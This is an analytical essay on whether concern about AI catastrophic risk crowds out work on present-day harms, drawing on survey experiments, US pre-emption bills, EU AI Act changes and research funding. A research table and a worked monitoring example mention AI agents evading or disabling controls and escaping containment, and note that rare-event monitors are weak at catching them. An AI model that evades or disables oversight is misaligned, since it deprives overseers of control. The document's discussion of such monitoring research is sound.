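Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

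| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results at the usual 5% level.

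Reading about extinction therefore made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The drop of 0.42 points in the second study just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. The unweighted average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. People in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

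This is good evidence against the idea that frightening stories make individual readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas newspaper editors and ministers have limited space and time and must choose which dangers to prioritise.

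A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to regulators' attention, expertise and funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

Critics would have to establish a chain of causes to show that institutions are distracted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw effort away from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first link, that ChatGPT increased investment in AI and the investment made people worry about extinction. It also casts doubt on the second link, because companies show strong concern about immediate harms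 that damage their brands. Chatbot companies added safeguards after families sued them, which is consistent with that account.

Companies can use either kind of risk to resist regulation. Tokson and colleagues complain that executives can talk about distant dangers while opposing rules on current products. Arnold and Toner quote an executive who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening", which would rule out acting early against a catastrophe. The public seems less reluctant to regulate. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

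### Legislative time and bargains

American states have not neglected present-day harms in favour of catastrophic risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a few dealt with catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53. These counts don't measure how strong the laws are, but many more would deal with catastrophic risk if it had taken over state politics.

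In Congress, the two aims came into conflict through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have set safety rules for frontier developers and increased CAISI's funding. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* warned that this could displace some child safety bills without an adequate federal replacement.

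The danger lay in the broad definition of development. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that it covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happened after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one requiring changes to training, testing or design.

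Suppose one state requires chatbots to show suicidal users a crisis hotline number, and another requires developers to test before release whether a model encourages self-harm in long conversations. The draft would probably have left the hotline law in place, because a company can add the number when it deploys the chatbot, but it might have overridden the testing law. The testing law is much more likely to produce research, since OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The draft could therefore have removed some of the state rules on present-day harms that were most useful for research.

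Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. But Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would affect two California laws with little connection to catastrophic risk. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other concerns watermarks on AI-generated content. In a letter described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

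Bullock, who works mainly on catastrophic risk, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its pre-emption clause made it harmful overall. Bullock suggested a "one-to-one" trade, in which federal audits, transparency rules and incident reports would replace only their state equivalents. Bullock thought most child safety advocates would then probably support the bill or stay neutral.

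The FRONTIER Act moved a long way towards that trade in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the only new substantive obligations that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing on AI developers are those on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules. A state could therefore still require the self-harm test, at least to protect minors.

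Bullock then called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The condition is sensible because a gap would give developers less reason to improve their tests while officials wrote the new rules.

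Protection against some present-day harms is less certain than protection against harm to children. New York City's hiring audit rules should survive because they apply to employers, who are deployers. But if a state required the developer of a hiring tool to commission bias audits, a court might treat the law either as a new audit duty, which the bill forbids, or as part of general civil rights law, which it preserves. Trahan's proposed "floor preemption", published in outline on 19 November, would save any state law more protective than the federal one. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but fewer tests than federal law.

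Supporters of pre-emption have also used child safety to bargain for it. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reported talks in June about combining limits on state AI laws with federal bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said the limits would apply only to subjects covered by the federal package. Democrats who wanted the child safety rules still objected. *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell saw no need to tie the rules to "bad AI policy".

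A bill on present-day harms nonetheless advanced further in the House than the FRONTIER Act. By mid-July, the House had passed the KIDS Act, a child safety package (Miller, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, 2026). The package would require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, give crisis hotline information when users discuss suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use (Broadband Breakfast, *House Leaders Reach Deal on Kids Online Safety Package*, 2026). Companies could do all three with existing methods, so those duties would create little demand for research.

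The House passed the child safety package before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, so this case doesn't show that work on one bill delayed the other. Competition for committee time is still plausible, because the same House committee handled the package and is responsible for the Act. A better test would compare how committees divided their hearings and staff time when both kinds of bill were pending.

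One way to reduce conflict is to divide the subjects between levels of government. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks to Congress. A single test that serves both purposes would be hard to assign to either level. Fiefia's own bill combined the two aims. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. Combining the aims did not protect the bill, which passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

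The EU made another kind of trade in 2026. An amendment to its AI Act, in force since 27 July, banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. It also postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties moved from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

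The EU's duties on the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so someone whom biased software rejects for a job must wait for protection while rules on catastrophic risk are in force. This resembles the outcome that ethicists fear, but the Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were late and companies found the rules hard to implement, not because of catastrophic risk. The amendment quickly protected people from one present-day harm but delayed protection from several others. It probably also reduced the demand for research, because the postponed duties would have made companies assess and manage risks in systems they wanted to keep selling, whereas the makers of a banned app can withdraw it.

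### Research money

Funders don't report AI safety spending on present-day harms and catastrophic risk separately, so individual programmes give only a rough impression of the split. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the NSF announced a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, with support from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The two programmes were about the same size, but the safety programme also covered systems already in use, so its budget can't be counted as money for catastrophic risk alone.

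Charities have spent heavily on both present-day harms and future risks. In October 2025, a group of American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering subjects such as democracy, education and work. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research earlier that year. Comparing the two totals would be misleading because much of the Humanity AI money will pay for things other than research, and Open Philanthropy also makes other grants.

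The largest figure is even harder to interpret. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", but OpenAI's October 2025 announcement divided the same sum between health research and AI resilience without giving either share. Depending on the split, the resilience funding could be many times larger than all the other programmes mentioned here or add relatively little.

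Funding totals would not settle the dispute. Competition means that one kind of research loses money because the other gains it, so researchers would have to follow the same funder over time. The British government supplied a possible example in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias. However, the institute also set up a team to study criminal misuse, including child sexual abuse images, so the shift away from bias was partly toward another present-day harm.

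Political decisions can also cut research on present-day harms without helping research on catastrophic risk. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants it associated with diversity or misinformation because they no longer matched its priorities. Anyone comparing the number of fairness grants before and after that month would find a loss that safety researchers did not cause.

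### Which research serves which aim

The two aims compete less for money when the same research serves both. The table sorts topics by where their results are most useful.

| Research topic | Main use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to misuse | Both | A method that defeats a model's safeguards may produce a sexual deepfake or help with a pathogen |
| Monitoring | Both | Developers need to find rare dangerous events, such as a user in crisis or an AI agent evading controls |
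| Evaluation methods | Both | Poor tests can hide bad medical advice as well as deception |
| Incident tracking | Both | Reports help officials respond to current failures and may reveal how more powerful systems will fail |
| Bias audits | Present | They compare how a system treats groups of people, which reveals little about whether it would resist human control |
| Provenance of images | Present | Watermarks and signed records help people recognise fakes but don't make the model itself safer |
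| Oversight of systems more capable than people | Future | People can still check much of what current products do, but will need help as systems surpass them |
| Containing a system that tries to escape | Future | Ordinary customers rarely face this danger, so it has little value in current products |

Research relevant to both present-day harms and future risks can still help with one more than the other. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If 0.15% of a million conversations contain signs of suicidal planning, the monitor raises about 11,300 alarms, of which 1,350 are real. Human reviewers could probably cope with that. If only one conversation in a million involves an AI agent trying to disable its controls, reviewers would have to search about 10,000 false alarms for a single real case. A monitor good enough to detect suicidal planning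 may therefore be useless for detecting rogue agents, although progress on detecting rogue agents would probably help with both.

Oversight of more capable systems may also become useful sooner than the table suggests. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested one approach in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A lawyer who relies on an AI summary of 10,000 documents already has a similar problem, because they can't read them all.

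Research that addresses both present-day harms and catastrophic risk limits how much either side can lose when funding shifts. Suppose a public institute spends $60 million on such shared research, $25 million on present-day harms alone and $15 million on catastrophic risk alone. If it moved $15 million from the second category to the third, total spending relevant to present-day harms would fall from $85 million to $70 million, or about 18%. If the institute had no shared research and split the same $100 million equally, moving $15 million would cut that spending by 30%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense to start with work that serves both aims, such as the better measurement Arnold and Toner call for. Regulators also lack reliable ways to measure either kind of harm.

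### Putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead want a broad set of defences, only one of which is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. RAND (2026) also wants resilience to be the main goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

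Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, an attacker blocked by a careful developer's safeguards can use another model, so society also has to become harder to attack. A hospital could keep backups of its records that an intruder cannot reach, and a DNA synthesis company could check orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures avoid much of the dispute between the camps, since the same backups would help against an ordinary criminal today and an AI-assisted attack in five years.

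Governments have been slow to invest in resilience. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives two reasons: the American federal government is bad at ordinary policymaking, and officials find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. The essay warns that governments that neglect resilience may later resort to more burdensome and less effective measures, such as restricting access to models.

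But resilience isn't neglected everywhere. Britain's £165 million for biosecurity is about six times the size of its Alignment Project. Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest in the question, because in the same essay they announced a non-profit to work on it. And resilience offers more protection against criminals who use AI for familiar kinds of attack than against a system that escapes human control and adapts to each new defence.

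Spending on resilience would also do little to increase the work that a spending floor would count as safety research. Backing up hospital records protects patients but does not show how to make a model safe. If legislators let developers count resilience towards a required share for safety research, a company could meet the requirement with cybersecurity work it already does. ITPro asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" means, and they could not fully agree. Some used it for restoring data after an AI agent's mistake, and others for avoiding dependence on a single supplier. A separate fund for specific defences would be easier to audit and would leave the research requirement intact.
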